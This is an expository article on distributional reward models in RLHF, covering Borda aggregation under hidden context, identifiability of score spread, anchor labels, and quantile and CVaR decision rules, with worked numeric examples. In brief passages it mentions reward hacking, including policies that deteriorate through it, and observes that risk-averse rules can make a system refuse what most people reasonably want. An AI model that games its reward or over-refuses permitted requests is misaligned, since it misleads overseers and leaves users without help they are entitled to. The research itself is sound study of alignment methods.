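# Risk-averse and pluralistic decision rules for AI systems that predict a range of human judgments

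## Reward models that predict a range of human judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it to train or steer a chatbot. People often disagree about what a good answer is, but most reward models return a single number, which can't show that disagreement. A response that everybody finds tolerable can get the same score as one that most people love and a few find appalling. A distributional reward model instead predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so it can represent how opinions vary.

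A developer who has such a distribution still needs a rule for choosing a response. Taking the mean discards the spread. Risk-averse rules use the lower end of the predicted scores, or lower the mean where opinion is divided. Egalitarian rules, which come from welfare economics and political philosophy, give extra weight to whoever fares worse. A pluralistic system may give several views on a contested question and let the reader choose. Such rules can protect a minority from answers it finds harmful, but they can also lead a system to refuse things that most people reasonably want, and some of them give the most restrictive annotators (the people who supply the judgments) something close to a veto.

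### From comparisons to a policy

The standard training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is part of post-training, a term that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses for everything after a language model's large-scale training on web text. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can explain what makes it acceptable (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

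Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(annotator prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices.

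In the Bradley-Terry model, each response has one true worth, and annotators choose differently because they perceive that worth through random noise. The model therefore makes no distinction between two annotators who disagree and one annotator who chooses differently on two different days.

The trained reward model then steers a policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a rule for choosing responses. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

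average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the two usual reasons for including it. It discourages reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good, and it preserves the model's competence with language. The number β controls how far the policy can drift from the starting model to increase reward.

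This objective has an exact solution if one ignores the practical limits of training. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 7 when β is 2, and by nearly 150 when β is 5. Halpern and colleagues conclude that optimization can magnify an aggregation error that looked minor in the reward model.

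Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Disagreement between people is still a problem for these methods. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, and describe what RLHF fits as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user.

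### Hidden context and the Borda count

Some disagreements between annotators can reasonably be modeled as noisy estimates of a single true value, such as when two tired annotators compare near-identical summaries, but this model fits others poorly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not available to the reward model.

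Their example is a company that builds a college admissions assistant for high school students. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. Family income shapes these judgments, but the reward model's input includes only the text. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

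Income is one kind of hidden context, and the criterion that annotators use is another. If half the annotators pick the more helpful response and half pick the less harmful one, and the developer pools the data, the reward model has no information about which criterion produced a given label. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count facts available to the annotator but not to the model. They include human inconsistency too, so the concept is wider than disagreement between people.

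Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training on data like this produces a reward model whose scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure taken from an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen response.

The proof starts from the point where training can improve no further. There, the win rate that the formula predicts for each response, averaged over its rivals, must equal the response's average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so responses with higher average win rates get higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo and specify that the result requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give every response its own score. Real reward models score all responses through the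 same parameters, and the survey reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can then rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Many developers also reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, which replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, under which a response's rank depends on how many head-to-head majorities it wins. The Borda rule is best read as an idealized description of the standard method, which deployed systems approximate to an unknown degree.

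The Borda count ignores how much anyone has at stake. Each comparison counts as one vote, so a mildly bored user's vote weighs the same as that of a student who would otherwise miss out on college. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of value when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but a response that mentions it loses four out of five comparisons against one that leaves it out.

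Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as an identity. Replacing a response's value to each annotator with its percentile in that annotator's ranking of all the responses, then averaging over annotators, gives the Borda count. Percentiles limit the effect of extreme values, because an annotator's favorite response gets the top percentile however much they value it, and their least favorite gets the bottom percentile however bad they think it is.

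Borda can rank responses differently from their average values even when majorities agree with the averages. In a counterexample from the same paper, six annotators in ten value response *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Nine in ten value *b* at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values *c* at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. The Borda counts are 0.57 for *a*, 0.60 for *b* and 0.33 for *c*, so the reward model ranks *b* first. This happens because nine in ten annotators prefer *b* to *c*, and Borda counts how often a response wins, however small the margin.

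The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every response, which probably covers a good deal of ordinary annotation error. It is also not obvious that a reward model should track the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda gives some protection against that because it ignores how strong preferences are. Still, a reward model does not in general measure average value to users. To bound the loss, Gölz and colleagues compare the best average utility a policy could reach with what RLHF reaches in the worst case. They find that even with no KL penalty, the ratio of the first to the second grows at least in proportion to how sharply users' choices follow their utilities.

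### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reward model that gives each response a single score can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores. If annotators split 60 to 40, a Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of about 0.4 points. The gap is the same whether the annotators all found the responses nearly equal and more or less guessed, or two camps strongly preferred opposite responses.

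Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution is meant to cover the values the response takes as the hidden context varies, for instance from one annotator to the next. They built two versions.

In the mean-and-variance version the model outputs two numbers for a response *a*, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the predicted scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with those parameters. To predict a comparison between *a* and *b*, imagine drawing one score from each distribution. The difference between the draws is itself normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². The chance that *a* comes out ahead is therefore

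Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When an annotator has preferred *a*, the training loss is minus the logarithm of this quantity. A response that wins some comparisons and loses others unpredictably can lower its loss by taking on a larger σ, which an ordinary reward model has no way to do.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments, and the model assigns a probability to each. The chance that *a* beats *b* is the total probability of all pairs of scores in which *a*'s is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again minus the logarithm of this probability. This version can represent two groups of judgments, one near the bottom of the scale and one near the top.

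Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the idea on a synthetic problem in which the alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an alternative equalled the number itself. From 0.8 up, a coin flip hidden from the model either doubled the utility or set it to zero. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda count drops by roughly half there, because the alternatives above 0.8 lose nearly all their comparisons when the coin flip sets their utility to zero. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count closely, and the distributional models predicted high variance above 0.8.

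For real data they needed a summary of how much hidden context a dataset contains, and they adapted r², the familiar measure of explained variance from regression:

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

The numerator measures how much scores differ between responses, and the second part of the denominator measures how much they differ for the same response. An r² near 1 means that the text of the response almost determines its score. The remainder, 1 − r², is the share of variance that the model attributes to hidden context.

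The test data came from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels only, 0.77 on harmlessness labels only, and 0.53 on the two combined. The model was not given the information that the combined data mixed two criteria. The categorical model showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

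In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so a model could guess the criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This means the experiment shows that the method finds context that was deliberately hidden, and the effect would presumably be smaller in the dataset as collected. The two versions of the model also give different estimates of the share of hidden context in the same helpfulness data, 11% and 37%. Part of that gap may come from a term in the categorical model's training that rewards spread-out predictions. r² looks usable for comparing datasets under one version of the model, but less so as an absolute measurement. The same paper also uses the low end of the predicted distributions against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot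 into harmful answers.

Later work has mostly focused on the shape of the distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets where several people had judged the same item. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rate single responses from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of examples, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where annotators compare pairs of responses, they took opposite sides on 46% of examples when asked for an overall preference, but agreed completely on 87% when asked about harmlessness. Much of the disagreement is therefore between opposing groups rather than small variation around a consensus, and the amount depends heavily on the question asked.

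A normal distribution cannot represent separate camps because it has a single peak, and a categorical distribution can represent them only as finely as its bins allow. Wang and colleagues replace both with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward. Repeating this 32 times per response gives a sample of scores whose distribution can take any shape. On HelpSteer2, the predicted distributions for helpfulness were an average of 0.80 points from the actual human ratings, compared with 1.03 for a single distribution fitted to the whole dataset. An error of 0.80 points is still large on a scale from 0 to 4. Separately, Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone are not enough to determine the means and variances in the normal version.

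### Disagreement and estimation uncertainty

A reward model can also be unsure of a score because it has seen too few examples. More data reduces this estimation uncertainty, which is usually called epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. Disagreement is spread that exists because people or criteria differ. More data makes the estimate of this spread more precise but does not change the spread itself. Disagreement is included in aleatoric uncertainty, the usual term for variation in the data itself.

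Siththaranjan and colleagues say that distributional preference learning targets hidden context and does not try to model the effects of limited data. Its distributions need not narrow to a point, even with infinitely many comparisons. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model instead assumes a fixed reward for each response and attributes all the randomness to the annotator's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself can only be epistemic.

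Estimation uncertainty and human disagreement need different measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates both. It measures estimation uncertainty by training an ensemble, several copies of a value-predicting network, and taking the spread of their outputs. It measures disagreement by collecting several human ratings of the same item and taking the spread of those ratings. The field's terminology can blur this distinction, because a literature survey by Fang and colleagues lists ensembles as one family of distributional reward models, alongside mean-and-variance and categorical models. With plenty of training data, the networks in an ensemble may all give the same score to a response that people disagree about.

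A model's uncertainty seems to be a poor proxy for human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image classifiers with the disagreement among human annotators on two image benchmarks, and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. Labeling images is very different from judging chatbot answers, so the exact figures may not apply to reward models.

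A decision rule may be cautious because the reward model's estimates are uncertain or because people disagree. Collecting more labels can remove the need for the first kind of caution, but it doesn't settle disagreements. A rule that is cautious about disagreement therefore has to favor some people's judgments over others', or at least decide whose low scores count. In practice, a distributional reward model trained on finite data contains both estimation uncertainty and disagreement. Its predicted spread, σ, is also an estimate, and it may be least reliable on the unusual prompts where a developer would most like to use it.

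### Ten annotators and three responses

A small example with made-up scores helps in comparing decision rules. Ten annotators score three responses to the same contested prompt, and higher scores are better. Response A answers the question directly, Response B sets out several views, and Response C is a refusal. The same eight annotators form the majority in every row.

| Response | Eight annotators | Two annotators | Mean | Standard deviation |
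|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct answer | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| B: several views | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| C: refusal | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

Maximizing the mean rating selects A. Eight people each rate A 2 points above B, and the two dissenters each rate it 2 points below B, so A's mean is 1.2 points higher than B's. Nobody is enthusiastic about the refusal, but it is the only response the two dissenters rate above 3.

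The spread in each response's scores in the table comes entirely from disagreement among annotators. By the formula above, r² for these three responses is 0.29, so about 71% of the variance in scores depends on who is judging and 29% on which response they judge. The table also shows that a normal distribution fits poorly when annotators split into two camps. A normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation puts about 2% of its probability at or below a score of 1, where 20% of the annotators are, and about 31% above 9, where there are none.

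An ordinary reward model trained on comparisons from these ten people would also rank A first. A wins 80% of its comparisons with either rival, and B wins 80% of its comparisons with C, so the Borda order is A, B, C, the same as the order of the means. The two orders match partly by luck. Suppose the eight had scored the responses 7.1, 7.0 and 6.9, and the two had kept their scores. Each annotator would still rank the responses in the same order, so the comparison data would not change. But the means would be 5.9 for A, 6.2 for B and 6.5 for C, so C, the refusal, would have the highest mean.

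## Whether preference data reveal how much people disagree

In the last example, new scores for eight annotators reversed the order of the means without changing a single comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can rule this out, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses, *a* and *b*. Everyone values *a* at 0, while half the annotators value *b* at 3 and the other half value it at −1. On average *b* is worth 1, so it is the better response. If the two values are instead 1 and −3, *b* is worth −1 on average and *a* is better. In both cases *b* wins half its comparisons with *a*, so the data are identical and a learning method has to return the same ranking, which will be wrong in one of the cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that when users' preferences differ, neither standard RLHF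 nor DPO can be relied on to find the policy with the highest average reward.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal how widely annotators' values are spread. Suppose half the annotators value *b* at 0.1 and the other half at −0.1. If the values were 10 and −10 instead, the comparisons would still split evenly, but the standard deviation would be a hundred times larger. A distributional reward model trained on these comparisons still returns a standard deviation, which must come partly from the model's assumptions.

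### Shifting and stretching the scores

Fang and colleagues identify two changes to a mean-and-variance reward model that leave every predicted preference the same. Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two means, divided by √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²). Adding a constant to every mean has no effect, because the constant cancels in the difference. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also has no effect, because the number cancels in the ratio. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, only the first change leaves the predictions the same, because the size of the noise is fixed in advance.

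Training on comparisons therefore can't determine the shift or scale, so a decision rule whose choice depends on them is partly arbitrary. A rule depends on them if replacing μ with cμ + d and σ with cσ changes its ranking of responses.

| Rule | Score after the change | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | cμ + d | Same |
| Quantile *q* | c(μ + z·σ) + d, where z = Φ⁻¹(q) | Same |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | c(μ − kσ) + d | Same |
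| Mean minus λ times the variance | c(μ − cλσ²) + d | Depends on c |
| Entropic value with risk parameter θ | c(μ − cθσ²/2) + d | Depends on c |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen bottom share of judgments, also keeps its ranking, because for a normal distribution it equals the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. The entropic value, −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θ × score)], weights low scores exponentially more than high ones. For a normal distribution it reduces to the variance penalty with λ = θ/2, so the two rules fail in the same way. For any distribution, multiplying the scores by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying θ by c.

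In the ten-annotator table, the rule's choice depends on the scale of the scores. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, the direct answer A scores 7.4 − 1.02 = 6.4, B scores 5.9 and the refusal C scores 4.2, so the rule picks A. Doubling everyone's scores changes the totals to 10.7, 11.4 and 8.3, and the rule picks B. Multiplying the original scores by ten changes the totals to −28.4, 36.4 and 40.4, and the rule picks C. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three versions, and so are the preferences that the mean-and-variance model predicts.

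A fixed threshold has the same problem. A developer might show several views whenever the standard deviation exceeds 2. In the original table, only A exceeds this threshold. Doubling the scores puts both A and B above it, and halving them puts none above it. A developer can tune a threshold or a variance coefficient to get sensible results on one trained model, but has no reason to expect the same number to work for the next model, even one trained on the same comparisons.

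The categorical version of the model is even less constrained. Its loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so any relabeling of the ten scores that keeps their order gives the same predictions. Suppose response X always gets a score of 5, and response Y gets 1 half the time and 8 the other half. X's mean is 5 and Y's is 4.5. If the score labeled 8 were labeled 12 instead, Y's mean would be 6.5, higher than X's. X ranks higher by a low quantile under either labeling. So in this version, even ranking responses by their means requires the assumption that the scores are evenly spaced, which ranking by a quantile does not need.

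### Different scales for different prompts

Annotators almost always compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons leave the shift and scale of the rewards undetermined for each prompt separately. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that, in a version of the Bradley-Terry model where the amount of noise varies by prompt, multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same prompt-dependent factor does not change the choice probabilities.

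This does not affect a rule that picks the response with the best low quantile among several candidates for one prompt, but it does affect comparisons between prompts. A developer who ranks prompts by predicted standard deviation to find the contested ones may be ranking them partly by an arbitrary scale. A dataset-wide r² is also affected. A common scale cancels out of it, but shifts that differ between prompts change the variance of the means and therefore change r².

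Policy training depends on the scale too, because it uses the size of a reward as well as its rank. Doubling the scale on one prompt has the same effect as doubling β there. A quantile can rank every response correctly and still push the policy much harder on some prompts than on others. In practice a single network scores all the prompts and probably gives similar prompts similar scales. That is a habit of the network, though, and the comparisons do nothing to enforce it. (Scales can also differ between groups of annotators, which matters for rules that compare how well groups fare.)

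### When one annotator judges both responses

The mean-and-variance and categorical models have a second problem. To predict a comparison, they draw a score for each response independently, as if a different annotator had scored each one, although in the data the same annotator judges both.

Suppose half the annotators are lenient and score two responses 8 and 7, while the other half are harsh and score them 4 and 3. Each response's scores have a standard deviation of 2, but everyone prefers the first response, so the comparisons show no disagreement. A model that treats the two scores as independent normal draws, with the true means and standard deviations, would predict that only 64% of annotators prefer the first response. It can fit the unanimous data only by shrinking its standard deviations relative to the gap between the means, which removes the difference between harsh and lenient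 annotators from its estimates.

Whether this is a loss depends on why the harsh graders give low scores. If they just use the bottom of the scale more, a rule that gives weight to low scores works better when the data don't reflect that habit. If both responses serve them badly, the comparisons leave out something a cautious developer would want to know, such as the need for a third response.

The missing ingredient is the correlation ρ between one annotator's two scores. The variance of the difference between the scores is

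σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)

and the independent model sets ρ to zero. In the ten-annotator table, the people who score A high also score B high, and ρ is 1. The difference between A and B then has a standard deviation of 1.6, but independent draws give 3.6. Between A and C, ρ is −1 and the standard deviation is 3.6, compared with 3.2 under independence.

In these ten people's comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 80% of the time. If the three responses had similar spreads, the independent model would predict a much higher win rate for A over C, because the gap between the means of A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The model can match all three win rates only with very unequal spreads, and it can do so in two opposite ways. The table gives each response's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

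| | A: direct answer | B: several views | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 7.4 (3.2) | 6.2 (1.6) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| One fit | 0.84 (1) | 0 (0.0001) | −0.0084 (0.01) |
| Another fit | 0.0084 (0.01) | 0 (0.0001) | −0.84 (1) |

Both fits reproduce the comparisons almost perfectly. One puts nearly all the disagreement on the direct answer, and the other puts it on the refusal, the response these annotators disagree about least. The 1% quantile picks B under both fits, although C has the highest minimum score in the actual table. A real network with shared parameters would not produce fits this extreme. Still, a quantile that is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale can be wrong for other reasons, so passing that test is only a minimum requirement.

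In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add a term to the training loss for ρ, the correlation between the two responses' scores. They estimate ρ as the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. Ties are a rough proxy for correlation. In the ten-annotator table, the scores of A and B are perfectly correlated, but the estimate would be zero because no annotator scores them the same.

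Another change by Zhang and colleagues helps more directly with the scale. Their annotators also marked whether a preference was slight or significant, and the model treats a score difference under 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight, and anything larger as significant. Stretching all the scores would therefore predict too many significant preferences. The fixed cut-points determine the scale for each prompt, provided that annotators mean roughly the same thing by "significantly better", but they don't determine the shift.

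### What a split vote can mean

Anonymous comparisons can't show whether people disagree, let alone how much. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of responses on which the votes split 50 to 50. The annotators may belong to two fixed camps, they may all be answering at random, or they may all think that the responses are tied or can't be compared, but the form made them pick one. The first case calls for serving each camp separately, the second for averaging away the noise, and the third for asking a further question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices from anonymous annotators identify only the overall balance of opinion, unless the vote is unanimous.

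They propose two additions to the data. The first is to ask the same annotator the same question twice, which measures lasting disagreement. This is the variance between annotators in their average vote, with votes coded as +1 and −1. It equals twice the difference between the rate at which two different annotators disagree and the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves. For A against B in the ten-annotator table, two randomly drawn annotators disagree 32% of the time, so lasting disagreement is 0.64 if annotators never contradict themselves and zero if they do so 32% of the time. The second addition is an option to abstain or declare a tie, which measures the remaining quantity directly.

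In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave three cases (hidden ties, fixed camps and noise) the same vote splits. A rule that used only forced choices picked the right action about as often as chance. Repeats alone could not distinguish hidden ties from noise, and abstentions alone could not distinguish fixed camps from noise, but using both identified the right action in all three cases. The simulations used 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 repeats and abstention labels. The paper's formal guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs per question for 95% confidence at the simulated settings, which no developer would collect. The guarantee also assumes that, given an annotator's stable opinion, their second answer does not depend on their first. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, and the method will then overstate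 lasting disagreement.

Linking different comparisons by the same annotator can reveal patterns of disagreement that separate pairwise votes do not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues on DPO when users belong to unobserved subpopulations. They argue that pairwise labels may not be enough to separate the subpopulations, so "ternary" or otherwise richer feedback is needed. For example, suppose that in a polarized population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a mixed population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote is 50–50 in both populations. Three-way rankings distinguish them because B is nobody's first choice in the polarized population but is the first choice of a third of people in the mixed one. Two linked comparisons would also distinguish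 them, since everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the polarized population, but only a third do in the mixed one.

Having only pairwise proportions limits which voting rules a developer can use afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its equivalents can be computed from these proportions. Counting first choices, for example, requires whole rankings.

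Rankings still don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a developer needs ratings to measure this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an unrestricted model fitted by least squares to people's actual utilities recovers the average utility of each response, whatever the hidden context. With several ratings of the same response, the developer can also measure their spread directly. However, differences in how harshly people grade then look like disagreement about the response. If the developer has recorded who gave each rating, they can subtract each annotator's average, but this also removes evidence that the system serves someone consistently badly.

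### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues try to get the missing information more cheaply. Along with the comparisons, they give the model two coarse labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. This amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹, then the mean and standard deviation follow exactly:

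σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For instance, if 90% of judgments of a response are above 4 and 30% are above 8, then σ is 2.2 and μ is 6.8. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, the scale also can't be shifted or stretched separately for each one.

The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Response A in the ten-annotator table gets eight scores of 9 and two of 1. With thresholds at 4 and 8, 80% of its scores pass both, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. The method therefore works worst when annotators split into two distant camps, which is the case a protective rule most needs to handle.

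In these experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from models rather than people. They used either an existing reward model, Skywork, or two DeepSeek language models that scored each response on six qualities, including accuracy and safety. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. A single scorer's verdict contains no disagreement between people, so the model can learn about human disagreement only from the comparisons.

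They trained on four datasets with several votes per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, not people. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on MultiPref, its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 78.3% without anchors to between 80.7% and 83.1% with them. Training on HelpSteer2 showed little gain, with accuracy of 88.2% without anchors and 87.6% to 88.8% with them. Results on a second benchmark, PPE-P, were mixed. For example, a smaller model trained on MultiPref with anchors from one of the DeepSeek models scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

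The improvement may come more from the quality of the models that supplied the anchors than from identification. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. Even coarse labels from such models contain some of what those models learned, and none of the baseline models received those labels. A simulation with known means and standard deviations gives better evidence for identification, because the anchored model recovered both. In the real data, anchors also weakened a strong correlation between predicted means and predicted standard deviations.

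In best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the best of up to 64 candidates, the anchored models beat all the baselines. In reinforcement learning, policies trained on the anchored models stayed stable, while those trained on the unanchored mean-and-variance model and on majority labels soon deteriorated through reward hacking. Another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the responses in both tests. The results therefore reflect general quality as one model measures it, and provide little evidence about whether the predicted spread matches the spread of human opinion.

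### What annotators disagree about

Even a perfect estimate of the spread would not show what annotators disagree about. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only aggregated labels. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses, excluding pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

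Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
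| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These figures are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 examples from each dataset. When three of the researchers labeled another 50 from each, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

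Style is the most common cause of these disagreements in both datasets. Most are not about values, and safety hardly features in HelpSteer2. A risk-averse rule that relies on spread learned from HelpSteer2 would therefore mostly avoid answers that are too long or badly formatted. MultiPref has more of the disagreements that motivate such rules. For example, one of its prompts asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other takes up the idea enthusiastically.

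Different causes of disagreement need different treatment. When a prompt is vague, annotators may be judging answers to different questions, and the system can ask what the user meant. If the disagreement disappears once the prompt is clear, there was no conflict of values to resolve. Errors are harder to handle, because some annotators may miss a mistake, while those who notice it may weigh it differently. Repeated labels can expose random carelessness, but they can't separate taste from values, since someone who dislikes bullet points will still dislike them next week. Saravanan and colleagues accordingly don't claim that all lasting disagreement deserves protection. Asking about each criterion separately seems more promising, given that MultiPref's annotators agreed far more often about harmlessness than about their overall preference.

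Zhang and colleagues also used 500 held-out examples from each dataset to test whether reward models can identify diverging pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Detecting divergence: MultiPref | Detecting divergence: HelpSteer2 | Predicting preferences: MultiPref | Predicting preferences: HelpSteer2 |
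|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65% | 68% |
| Mean and variance, independent draws | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, with cut-points and correlation | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66% | 68% |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | 0.65 | – | 66% |

Single-score models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting divergence, even when trained on every annotator's label. The original mean-and-variance design detected some divergence but became much worse at predicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues' version fixed the problem with predicting preferences, but they changed both the correlation term and the labels, so we can't tell from the table which change helped. The best detector learned from ratings, which fits the theory. With a score of 0.65, it would still rank a diverging pair below an agreed one about a third of the time.

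Detection may be more useful for finding the most divisive prompts than for judging every pair. Zhang and colleagues ran the categorical model over WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. They found that 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. They did not report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark, so it is unknown how much the model improves on a random sample.

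## Choosing by a low quantile of the predicted judgments

A developer with a whole distribution of predicted judgments can rank responses by how they fare with the people, or under the criteria, that score them lowest. The simplest rule of this kind fixes a small share q and ranks responses by their q-quantile, the score below which that share of the judgments falls. If F(x) is the share of judgments at or below x, then

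Q(q) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ q

At q = 0.5 the rule ranks responses by their medians, and as q approaches zero it ranks them by their lowest judgments.

A quantile is a single point in the distribution, so it takes no account of how bad the judgments below it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it averages the worst share α of the judgments:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(t) dt

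With ten annotators and α = 20%, CVaR is the average of the two lowest scores. It equals the mean when α is 100% and approaches the minimum as α shrinks. It is also the lowest average an adversary could produce by reweighting the judgments, if no judgment can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. With α = 10%, the adversary would give the lowest tenth of judgments ten times their normal weight and the rest no weight.

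### Computing the rules from a reward model

In a mean-and-variance reward model, both rules have a closed form. With Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal,

Q(q) = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

CVaR(α) = μ − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

The 10% quantile is therefore μ − 1.28σ and the 10% CVaR is μ − 1.75σ. At 1% the multiples are 2.33 and 2.67.

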